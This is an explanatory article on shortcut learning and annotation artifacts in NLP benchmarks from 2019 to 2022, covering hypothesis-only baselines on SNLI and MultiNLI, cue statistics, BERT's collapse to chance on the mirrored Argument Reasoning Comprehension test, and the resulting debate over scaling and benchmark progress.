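# Shortcut learning, dataset artifacts and the dispute over NLP benchmark progress, 2019–2022

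## Benchmarks, pretrained models and the scaling hypothesis

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, from translation to question answering. Researchers measure progress mainly with benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with known answers, used to score and compare models. From 2018 onwards, several groups found that language models with near-human benchmark scores were often using accidental cues in the test data instead of doing the intended task. Few people contested those findings, but researchers disagreed about what they meant, at a time when laboratories were building ever larger models and citing rising scores as evidence that increasing a model's size improved it.

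### How a benchmark works

To build a benchmark, researchers collect questions with correct answers and split them at random into a larger training set and a smaller test set. A model learns from the training set. The researchers hold back the test set until training is over, then measure the model's accuracy, which is the percentage of test questions it answers correctly. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with chance level and the human baseline. Chance level is the score expected from random guessing, about 33% when there are three equally common answers. The human baseline is the score people get on the same questions. Many benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score. Some leaderboards, such as those for GLUE (2018) and its successor SuperGLUE (2019), average scores across several tasks.

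Because the questions are split at random, the training and test sets share the same quirks. If the question writers had a habit that happens to give away the answer, it appears in both sets, and a model that learns it in training scores higher on the test.

### Natural language inference

Much of the early evidence came from a single task, natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argued that NLI should require almost nothing except a good representation of what sentences mean. Translation and dialogue also require other hard machine-learning skills, so it is difficult to tell from a score how much a model understands. A high NLI score therefore looked like fairly direct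 evidence of understanding.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) had already introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the first NLI dataset big enough to make neural networks competitive at the task. It contains 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker received the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and had to write one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the contradiction.

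Captions made contradiction easier to define because workers could assume that the premise and hypothesis described the same scene. Without that assumption, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" does not contradict "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", since the sentences could be about different boats. Each worker wrote one sentence for each label, so the three labels were almost equally common and chance level was about 34%.

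Bowman and colleagues also checked their labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label without knowing the author's, and the majority of the five votes became the official answer. At least three of the five agreed in 98% of cases, and all five in 58%. A single annotator gave the majority label 89% of the time, which is a rough human baseline. The check worked well for catching wrong labels, but it could not catch correct labels that a reader could guess from the hypothesis alone, because the workers judged each pair by itself and could not see patterns across thousands of sentences.

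By 2017 the best models were within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI, and its photo captions were simple sentences with little about time, belief or obligation. Williams and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, MultiNLI, by nearly the same method. Using 387 workers, they collected about 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The training set and the "matched" test set draw on five of the genres, and the "mismatched" test set draws on the other five. MultiNLI was clearly harder. ESIM, a neural network roughly tied for the best on SNLI at 86.7%, scored 72.3% on the matched questions. In the same experiments, a model that represented each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, ignoring word order, still scored 80.6% on SNLI.

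### Pretraining, fine-tuning and few-shot prompting

Until 2018, most NLP systems were designed for a single task and learned largely from labelled data for that task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) popularised a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, pretraining, a general-purpose network learns from unlabelled text. The Google team took about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, selected 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of these, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on either side. They also trained it to predict whether one passage really followed another. Because the correct answers come from the text itself, the training data can be as large as the supply of text.

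The second stage is fine-tuning, or further training of the pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. For NLI, Devlin and colleagues joined the premise and hypothesis into one sequence and added a small layer that produces a score for each of the three labels. They then adjusted all the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, also called parameters) over three passes through the MultiNLI training data. Each of their fine-tuning runs took at most an hour on one specialised processor. The larger version of BERT, with 340 million weights, scored 86.7% on MultiNLI, 4.6 points above the best earlier model.

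A year later Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, got better results from BERT's architecture by changing how it was trained. An improved procedure on roughly the original 16 gigabytes of text raised accuracy on MultiNLI's development questions from 86.6% to 89.0%. Ten times as much text raised it to 89.3%, and five times as many training steps to 90.2%. Individual MultiNLI annotators had matched the majority label 88.7% of the time, so by that measure a model had passed the human baseline two years after ESIM's 72%. More text and longer training accounted for part of the gain.

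Fine-tuning still needs a labelled dataset for every task, such as MultiNLI's training set of almost 393,000 pairs. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to do without such datasets. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and had learned only to predict the next piece of text. In few-shot prompting, the user gives the model solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the input. They also ran one-shot tests, with a single example, and zero-shot tests, with only an instruction. For example, an NLI question in this format might give a passage about New York rents, followed by "Manhattan comes cheap. true, false, or neither?" The model's answer is whichever of the three words it rates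 most probable.

Brown and colleagues tested their model with examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. They did so partly for convenience, but also because they accepted that fine-tuned models' benchmark scores, even at a nominally human level, might exaggerate their real ability. A very flexible model trained on a narrow dataset can easily learn that dataset's accidental regularities. A few dozen examples in a prompt give it much less to exploit, although a pattern common across the pretraining text could still mislead it.

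### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the view that larger models, more data and more computing power will by themselves yield most of the abilities that AI systems still lack. A precursor was *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power had outperformed methods built on human knowledge of the problem. The independent writer Gwern Branwen gave the hypothesis its best-known statement in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written in response to GPT-3. In the strong form that Branwen describes, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data at once.

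The quantitative support came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss, which is high when a model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next. With enough data and training, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

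where $N_c$ is a constant of about $8.8 \times 10^{13}$. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16%. Similar laws held for the amount of data and of computing power, some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude. The returns diminish, but they were predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues found no sign of the trend bending at the sizes they could reach.

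Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would translate into better performance on language tasks. An example in Branwen's essay shows why this cannot be determined from the loss. A model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle predicts text better than one that guesses between "he" and "she". Any reader would notice the difference, but it lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. To connect scale with ability, people therefore needed a separate measure of ability, and benchmarks were the one they had.

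Brown and colleagues accordingly trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, and plotted average accuracy over 42 benchmarks against size. The average rose with size, though they warned against treating it as a rigorous measure. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used the eight models' scores to project those of larger ones. Branwen, judging the graphs by eye, expected models to solve WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning about sentences, at around ten trillion parameters. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, by the research group Epoch AI, later back-tested such forecasts and found average scores moderately predictable from computing power and scores on single tasks less so. Forecasting has continued beyond the original benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that combines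 many benchmarks into one scale to forecast AI capabilities, because most single benchmarks reach their ceiling within years or even months.

Supporters of scaling also had reservations about these numbers. Branwen thought that the standard benchmarks had largely missed what was new in GPT-3, its flexibility in writing and in picking up tasks from examples, and so understated its ability. The findings about accidental cues suggested that scores could also overstate ability. If a model can earn points without doing the task, rising scores may partly reflect how well larger models exploit the test.

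### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its general name. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world conditions. A decision rule here is any relation between input and output that the network has learned to implement.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated shortcut learning with a small experiment in which they trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and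 nothing useful about what they looked like.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by which tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training data. In their experiment with pictures of stars and moons, the rule "star if there is a white pixel" is useless because both kinds of picture contain white pixels. Other rules fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. Several different rules may still pass the usual test, whose examples come from the same source as the training data. In the experiment, a network could pass by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An out-of-distribution test can distinguish these rules because its examples come from a different source or pattern than the training data. The position rule fails when the objects are moved, and the pixel-count rule fails when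 their sizes vary. The shape rule, which is the intended one, still works after both changes.

Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer, however. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", and a network cannot infer it from data that fit all three rules equally well. The rule a network learns also depends on its design. A convolutional network, a standard design for images that responds to a pattern wherever it occurs, could not have used position in this way. The researchers doubted that more data alone would help, since large real-world datasets also have systematic biases, such as cows mostly standing on grass, that remain as more photographs are added.

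The distinction also shows why MultiNLI's mismatched questions could settle little. Their premises come from genres absent from the training set, so they are out of distribution in topic and style. But workers from the same group wrote the hypotheses to much the same instructions, so a rule based on how those workers write contradictions would work just as well on the mismatched questions. ESIM scored 72.3% on the matched questions and 72.1% on the mismatched ones. That result is equally compatible with a robust grasp of inference and with a shortcut common to both sets.

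The dispute was over whether benchmark scores were rising because models were getting better at handling language or because they were getting better at exploiting the tests. Sceptics held that high scores on these benchmarks were no evidence of understanding, and so gave no reason to think that larger models were making real progress towards it. Critics of the benchmarks held that the findings mainly showed that the early tests were poor and that the field needed better ones. Supporters of scaling held that shortcuts resulted from narrow training and small models, and that broader data and larger models would reduce them.

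## Inference labels that could be predicted without the premise

An NLI label describes how two sentences are related, so one sentence should not be enough to predict it. A hypothesis such as "The man is sleeping" has no correct label without a premise. In 2018 two groups tested this on the standard datasets by training models on the hypotheses alone. Such a model, called a partial-input baseline, receives only part of each example. If it beats chance, that part must contain clues to the label.

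Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched questions and 52.3% on the mismatched ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Changing the genre of the premises barely lowered accuracy, as one would expect if the clues to the label came from the people who wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues called these clues annotation artifacts, meaning regularities that the writing or labelling process leaves in a dataset and that predict the label without the intended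 reasoning.

### The cue words and where they came from

To find the words responsible, the researchers computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

PMI is the log of the ratio between how often a word and a label occur together and how often they would if they were unrelated. A word with no connection to a label has a PMI of zero, and one that appears under a label twice as often as expected has a PMI of log 2. Because rare words can get extreme values by chance, the researchers first added 100 to every count.

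Contradictions had the most obvious cues. Many contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", and others contained "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity a photograph might show. "Cat" was also a cue, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Gururangan and colleagues' conference poster included an example in which a worker given "Three dogs racing on racetrack" wrote "Three cats race on a track".

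Entailed hypotheses tended to use general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" in place of "dog", "guitar" and "beach". They also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, workers needed a detail that was plausible but not certain, and often added an adjective ("tall", "sad"), a superlative ("favorite") or a reason. For a caption about a group of female athletes, the poster gives the neutral hypothesis "They are huddled together because they are working together."

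Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens, counting punctuation, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Workers seem to have produced many entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses every word also appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones.

Gururangan and colleagues suggested that workers adopted these habits to write quickly, and that the instructions encouraged them. SNLI's guidelines gave an example about two dogs running through a field. Its entailed sentence uses "animals" and "outdoors" and leaves out the number of dogs, while its neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". This explanation fits the data well, but the researchers inferred it from the finished text and did not test it by giving new workers different instructions.

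None of this made individual labels wrong. "Three cats race on a track" does contradict a caption about three dogs. SNLI's label checks had missed the problem because it lay in the dataset as a whole, where certain ways of writing went with certain labels far more often than they should have.

### Other datasets and individual writers

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network instead of word counts. Their model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On SNLI it reached 69.0%, close to the fastText result. The four datasets where it did no better were the smallest, with at most about 10,000 examples each. They may have had fewer artifacts, or too little data for the model to learn from.

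The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses from scratch. Poliak and colleagues measured how often each word went with each label and found that "Nobody" appeared 52 times in SNLI, always in a contradiction. The makers of another dataset, FN+, had created false hypotheses by swapping a word for one that did not fit, which produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues sampled hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly and found that 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the others. The model could apparently get some labels right by recognising bad grammar.

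In one of the ten datasets, background knowledge is enough to predict some labels without the premise, even when the hypotheses are not badly written. Its hypotheses describe participants in an event, and the model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", as anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are could do. Poliak and colleagues considered such knowledge a legitimate part of understanding language, though questions that can be answered with it alone are poor tests of inference.

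Artifacts can also come from the habits of individual annotators. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few dozen workers had written most of the questions in each multiple-choice set. When BERT's input identified the worker who had written each example, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance. BERT could also often identify the workers who had written the most multiple-choice questions from the text alone.

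Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples from workers whose writing it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. Those workers might have written harder questions, so the researchers moved 10 to 30% of a single worker's examples into the training set, which should have made little difference if the questions were hard in themselves. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both multiple-choice datasets, so BERT had been unfamiliar with that worker's style. Accuracy barely changed on MultiNLI, which had more workers and far more examples. Its artifacts seem to come mainly from habits that many workers shared.

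### Competency problems

These studies identified cues without saying exactly when a correlation counts as an artifact. The word "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews than in hostile ones, so relying on it is not obviously a shortcut. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) strictly defined a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label. When a given word is present, each label should be correct half the time if there are two labels and a third of the time if there are three. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can be sarcastic or negated and works out the meaning from the whole sentence. On this view, every correlation between one word and a label is spurious if the purpose is to test understanding, even if it would be useful in a product that sorts reviews.

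Gardner and colleagues also gave a simple model of how human habits create artifacts. Suppose that someone is collecting reviews that contain "amazing", and that equal numbers of positive and negative ones come to mind. The collector keeps all the positive ones but discards each negative one with probability $r$, perhaps because it sounds odd. For every positive review kept, $1 - r$ negative ones survive on average, so the positive share is

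$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

Without bias, the share of positive reviews is one half. If the collector discards half of the negative reviews, that share rises to two thirds, and collecting more reviews in the same way does not lower it. More data only makes the imbalance easier for researchers and models to detect. Adding writers helps if their habits differ enough to cancel out, but not if they all read the same instructions.

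To decide whether an imbalance is larger than chance would produce, Gardner and colleagues used a standard test statistic:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias. Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 SNLI hypotheses and 45% of them are labelled contradiction, compared with an expected 33.3%. The difference is 0.117. The denominator, the typical size of a chance deviation, is $\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 1000}$, or about 0.0149, so $z$ is about 7.8. SNLI has some 28,000 different words, and a few would look unusual by chance, so the researchers set a strict threshold, equivalent to a $z$ of about 5, which this word easily exceeds.

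PMI would rank the same word fairly low. Without smoothing, PMI depends only on the percentage, so a word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, ranks far above it. Yet the rare word's $z$ is only about 2.4, which chance could easily produce among so many words. The $z$-test, which accounts for frequency, found many more artifacts in SNLI than PMI had. Some were ordinary words. "For" and "to" had the strongest statistical link to the neutral label, and "there" had the strongest to entailment.

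The definition depends on what counts as a single feature, a choice that Gardner and colleagues admitted is somewhat arbitrary. Words are an obvious candidate, but one could also require that no phrase or sentence length be informative about the label. No large dataset written by people is likely to meet this ideal, and the $z$-test shows how far a given dataset falls short.

### Whether models used the cues

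Any model can use a cue in the data, but models that also see the premise might not need it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had classified correctly without the premise, and "hard" examples, which it had not. They then trained three of the strongest NLI models of the time with the premises included and scored them on both sets.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
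|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

All three models did about 20 points worse on SNLI's hard questions, and the gap on MultiNLI was larger. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts and that researchers had overestimated their success. The gap is consistent with that, but questions with obvious cues may also be easier as inferences, since it takes little reasoning to see that a sleeping man is not running. The models can't have followed fastText's rule exactly, because fastText got every hard question wrong and they got 69 to 73% right.

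The hard questions could still contain artifacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, used an artificial version of SNLI to show that a dataset can pass the hypothesis-only test and still be trivially easy. They made three copies of every example, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the label. A model given only the hypothesis could do no better than chance, because each hypothesis appeared equally often with all three labels, but a model that was also given the premise could get every answer right by copying the label from it.

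They found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. A classifier built on BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. With the extra noun, it solved 15% of the questions that the hypothesis-only version had missed. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". No person could infer a contradiction from that word, but in the training data, children in captions that mention a camera are often smiling.

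A low score from a partial-input baseline does not show that a dataset is free of artifacts. A high score, according to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it". Testing whether models use a cue requires experiments on models trained on complete examples.

Gardner and colleagues gave a pretrained model fine-tuned on SNLI only a single word as input and recorded the probability it assigned to each label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it against the 50 with the weakest. The label's probability was higher with the strongly linked words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model had clearly learned the correlations, but a one-word input is so unnatural that it may reveal little about how the model treats the same word in a sentence.

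Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI examples that simple models had answered correctly, including a model that saw only the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise contradicts it, because the girl is walking the ox in a lush green field. In the edited premise she is riding it through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

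A version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on SNLI answered 76 to 90% of the edited questions correctly for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. It scored about 75% on 300 further questions from a related task, in which new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that the model had learned to use the premise despite the artifacts in its training data. They compared it to a person who studies from examples that allow cheating, and who has to cheat when given only half of each question but may still learn the task properly from complete ones.

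Their results only partly support that conclusion. The model's six SNLI scores average 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. Some of the drop may reflect harder questions, since the two researchers did not always agree on the edited labels. But the weak result on new entailments suggests that wording typical of a neutral hypothesis could still outweigh the premise.

A larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that how often models use the premise depends on the dataset. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues took NLI examples that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from an unrelated example. The correct answer should then be neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. Models fine-tuned on RTE, a much smaller dataset with weaker hypothesis-only cues,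 did so at least 97% of the time. Those fine-tuned on MultiNLI did so only 64 to 82% of the time, excluding one model that had learned the task poorly.

Even strong cues did not always lead models to ignore the rest of the input. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, a model that saw only the question did very well, yet models trained on complete examples changed their answers in about 98% of cases when given the wrong passage. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out because randomly paired captions often contradict each other, so their findings do not directly conflict with those of Srikanth and Rudinger. A model that only checked whether the two sentences shared words would also pass Elazar and colleagues' test, but the HANS test targets that rule.

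In one experiment, they fine-tuned one model on MultiNLI alone and another on MultiNLI plus mismatched pairs labelled neutral. Both scored 89.3% on MultiNLI's development set. The first changed its answer for 71.5% of the swapped premises and the second for 99.7%, a difference that the benchmark scores did not show.

### The same weakness in later benchmarks

Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), researchers had three language models write new hypotheses for part of SNLI. BERT classifiers given only those hypotheses reached 86 to 96% accuracy, well above the roughly 70% that similar classifiers reach on the human-written ones. The generated hypotheses followed much the same patterns as the workers'.

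The weakness extends beyond NLI. TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, but a model could do well on the original multiple-choice version by picking the odd one out among the answers. In 2025 its makers released a version with only one true and one false answer per question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model to choose between the two answers without seeing the question. It chose the true answer 83% of the time, where chance is 50%.

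On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, the same method scored 39%, compared with 25% by chance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with up to ten options per question, it scored 41%, compared with 10% by chance. A language model wrote additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspected that such options are easier to tell from the correct ones. They also cautioned that a model that is also given the question does not necessarily use these shortcuts.

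The 83% may partly reflect knowledge, since some misconceptions are recognisably false without the question, just as "The campaign was sentient" is false without a premise. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) excluded that possibility by using a classifier with no access to meaning, only six numbers per answer covering negation, hedging, length and variety of vocabulary. The classifier separated TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones with 68.9% accuracy, which fell to 62.5% without the most important number, the count of negations. Namjoo and colleagues pointed out that negation is often appropriate here, because the true answer to a question about a myth tends to be that something does not happen. Even so, a model could learn the pattern without learning which claims are true.

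To test whether classifiers rely on surface features of TruthfulQA's answers, researchers trained them on those answers, using the internal representations of nine language and text-embedding models. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new questions whose false answers had the surface features of TruthfulQA's true ones. Five of the nine did worse than chance, and the lowest scored 27%. That classifier scored 45% after the researchers retrained it on a subset of TruthfulQA filtered to remove most of the surface cues. On another 131 questions with naturally written answers, the filtering did not significantly change any of the nine classifiers' scores.

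## BERT on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task

On SNLI and MultiNLI, models raised their scores by using cues but may also have learned part of the task. In 2019 two researchers reported a starker case on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), where a model's near-human score fell to chance once they had balanced the cues. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) introduced the benchmark, which tests whether a model can work out what an argument takes for granted.

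People seldom state every step of an argument. Someone who says "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" assumes that it is bad to get wet. Habernal and colleagues called this unstated link between a reason and a claim a warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Each ARCT question gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, and the model must pick the warrant that makes the argument work. In one question the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google". The wrong option, called the alternative, is "All other search engines redirect to Google". If that were true, people would have no real choice, and the same reason would support the opposite claim.

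The correct warrant does not have to be true. One commenter argued that marijuana is not a gateway drug because milk is not one either, and the correct warrant for that argument is "milk is similar to marijuana".

The arguments came from readers' comments on 188 New York Times debates. Crowd workers first wrote the alternative warrant by imagining how the reason could support the opposite claim. They then changed it as little as possible to produce a warrant for the original claim. This gave 1,970 questions, with 1,210 in the training set and 444 in the test set. Habernal and colleagues gave ten questions each to 173 people, who averaged 79.8%. Those with extensive training in reasoning or logic averaged 90.9%. The researchers' best model scored 56.0%, while random guessing would score 50%.

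Habernal and colleagues knew that the order in which the warrants were written might leave traces in the text. One of their baselines used a language model to pick the *less* probable warrant, on the theory that an edited sentence would read slightly less naturally. It scored 61.7% on the development set but 50.0% on the test set.

They then ran a public competition on the task, which attracted 21 systems. The winner scored 71.2% and the runner-up 60.6%. *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers mentioned that negation words might bias the systems and described a remedy, but did not apply it. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao, of National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, came fourth. In *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018), they noted that their model lost relatively little accuracy on incomplete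 questions and "may not necessarily be learning the intended task".

### How much the word "not" gave away

A year later, in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on ARCT. Their model scored each warrant separately, together with the claim and reason, and chose the one with the higher score. Its best run reached 77.0% accuracy, less than three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao distrusted this result because answering the Google question requires knowing that Google is a search engine and how redirection affects consumer choice, and they did not think BERT had been given that knowledge.

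Niven and Kao looked for words that could reveal the answer and measured each one in two ways. A word is useful as a cue only if it appears in one warrant and not in the other. Its coverage $\xi$ is the share of all questions in which this happens. Its productivity $\pi$ is the share of those questions in which the word is in the correct warrant. With two options, picking the warrant with the word beats guessing if the word's productivity is above 0.5.

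The strongest single-word cue was "not". Rodrigues and colleagues explained that workers typically added it to turn one warrant into its opposite. Since workers wrote the correct warrant by editing the alternative, "not" would tend to appear in the correct one.

A model that always picks the warrant with "not", and guesses when the word does not separate the two, has an expected accuracy of

$$\xi\pi + \frac{1-\xi}{2}$$

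Over the whole dataset, "not" has a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61, so the rule scores $0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.18$, or about 57%. It scores about 60% on the training set, where the figures are 0.66 and 0.65, but only about 51.5% on the test set, where coverage is 0.77 and productivity is 0.52. "Not" alone therefore cannot explain a test score of 77%, or even 60%.

Besides "not", Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and in pairs such as "will not" and "cannot". On the questions that were easy for each model, BERT relied on "not" less than two simpler networks did. They concluded that BERT had learned when to ignore the word and use subtler combinations of cues instead.

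### BERT without the claim or the reason

Niven and Kao trained BERT on incomplete questions to find out how much such combinations could contribute, much as other researchers had trained NLI models on hypotheses alone. Without a claim and a reason, a question has no argument for a warrant to complete. They ran each version with 20 random seeds, which set the starting values of the new layer and the order of the training examples.

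| Input | Average | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 65.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2% | 50.3% | 73.2% |

Niven and Kao calculated that cues accounted for all of BERT's 77% accuracy in its best runs. BERT reached 71% with the warrants alone, cues involving the reason added four points, and cues involving the claim added two.

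The sum of the four-point and two-point gains is weak evidence. The gains come from different models and may be on the same questions, so one model might not achieve both. The best runs are also unrepresentative. Adding the reason to the warrants lowered median accuracy by ten points, and adding the claim lowered it by 17, probably because many of those runs failed to learn. The six points amount to about 26 of the 444 test questions, and the best score from 20 runs is partly due to luck.

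The medians support a more modest conclusion. The full model's median was 21 points above chance, and the median from warrants alone was 17.5 points above it, so BERT could achieve most of its gain over chance without seeing the rest of the argument. Cue words may not explain all of that gain. A simple network that ignored word order scored at most 60.6% from the warrants, ten points less than BERT. The correct warrants belong to arguments that real people made, while workers invented the alternatives to support the opposite claim. The correct ones may therefore more often be plausible statements about the world, which a model could use without following any argument.

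Comparing BERT's best run with the human average of 79.8% also made BERT look closer to human level than it was. BERT averaged 67.1% across all its runs, including five that failed to train and stayed near chance. Without those five, it averaged 71.6%, about eight points below untrained people and 19 below trained ones.

### The mirrored test set

ARCT's design allowed a more direct test. Each alternative warrant supports the opposite claim, so Niven and Kao could negate the claim and swap the correct answer. In the new version of the Google question, the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", the reason is the same, and the correct warrant is now "All other search engines redirect to Google". Most of the negated claims for the development and test questions already existed elsewhere in the dataset, and a native English speaker wrote the rest. Adding the new questions to the originals doubled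 the test set to 888.

In the mirrored set, every pair of warrants appears twice, with a different correct answer each time. A model that ignores the claim gives the same answer both times and gets exactly one right, so no cue in the warrants, however complex, can raise its score above 50%.

Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original questions and tested it on the mirrored set, where it averaged 50.4% and reached 53.3% in its best run. Rodrigues and colleagues later rebuilt six systems from the competition, and these scored between 46.6% and 55.5% on the revised data. Their reproduction of the winning system scored 71.4% on the original data and 50.0% on the revised data.

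The result soon became a standard example in the wider dispute, and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller cited it in 2020 in arguing that models trained only on text do not learn meaning. The NLP researcher Benjamin Heinzerling had responded early, with the essay *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019) in the online magazine The Gradient. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary signals from its handler. Heinzerling considered BERT's result a textbook case of the same effect. He said he had found BERT useful in his own work, but he thought researchers should assume a high-scoring model had learned nothing useful until someone showed otherwise.

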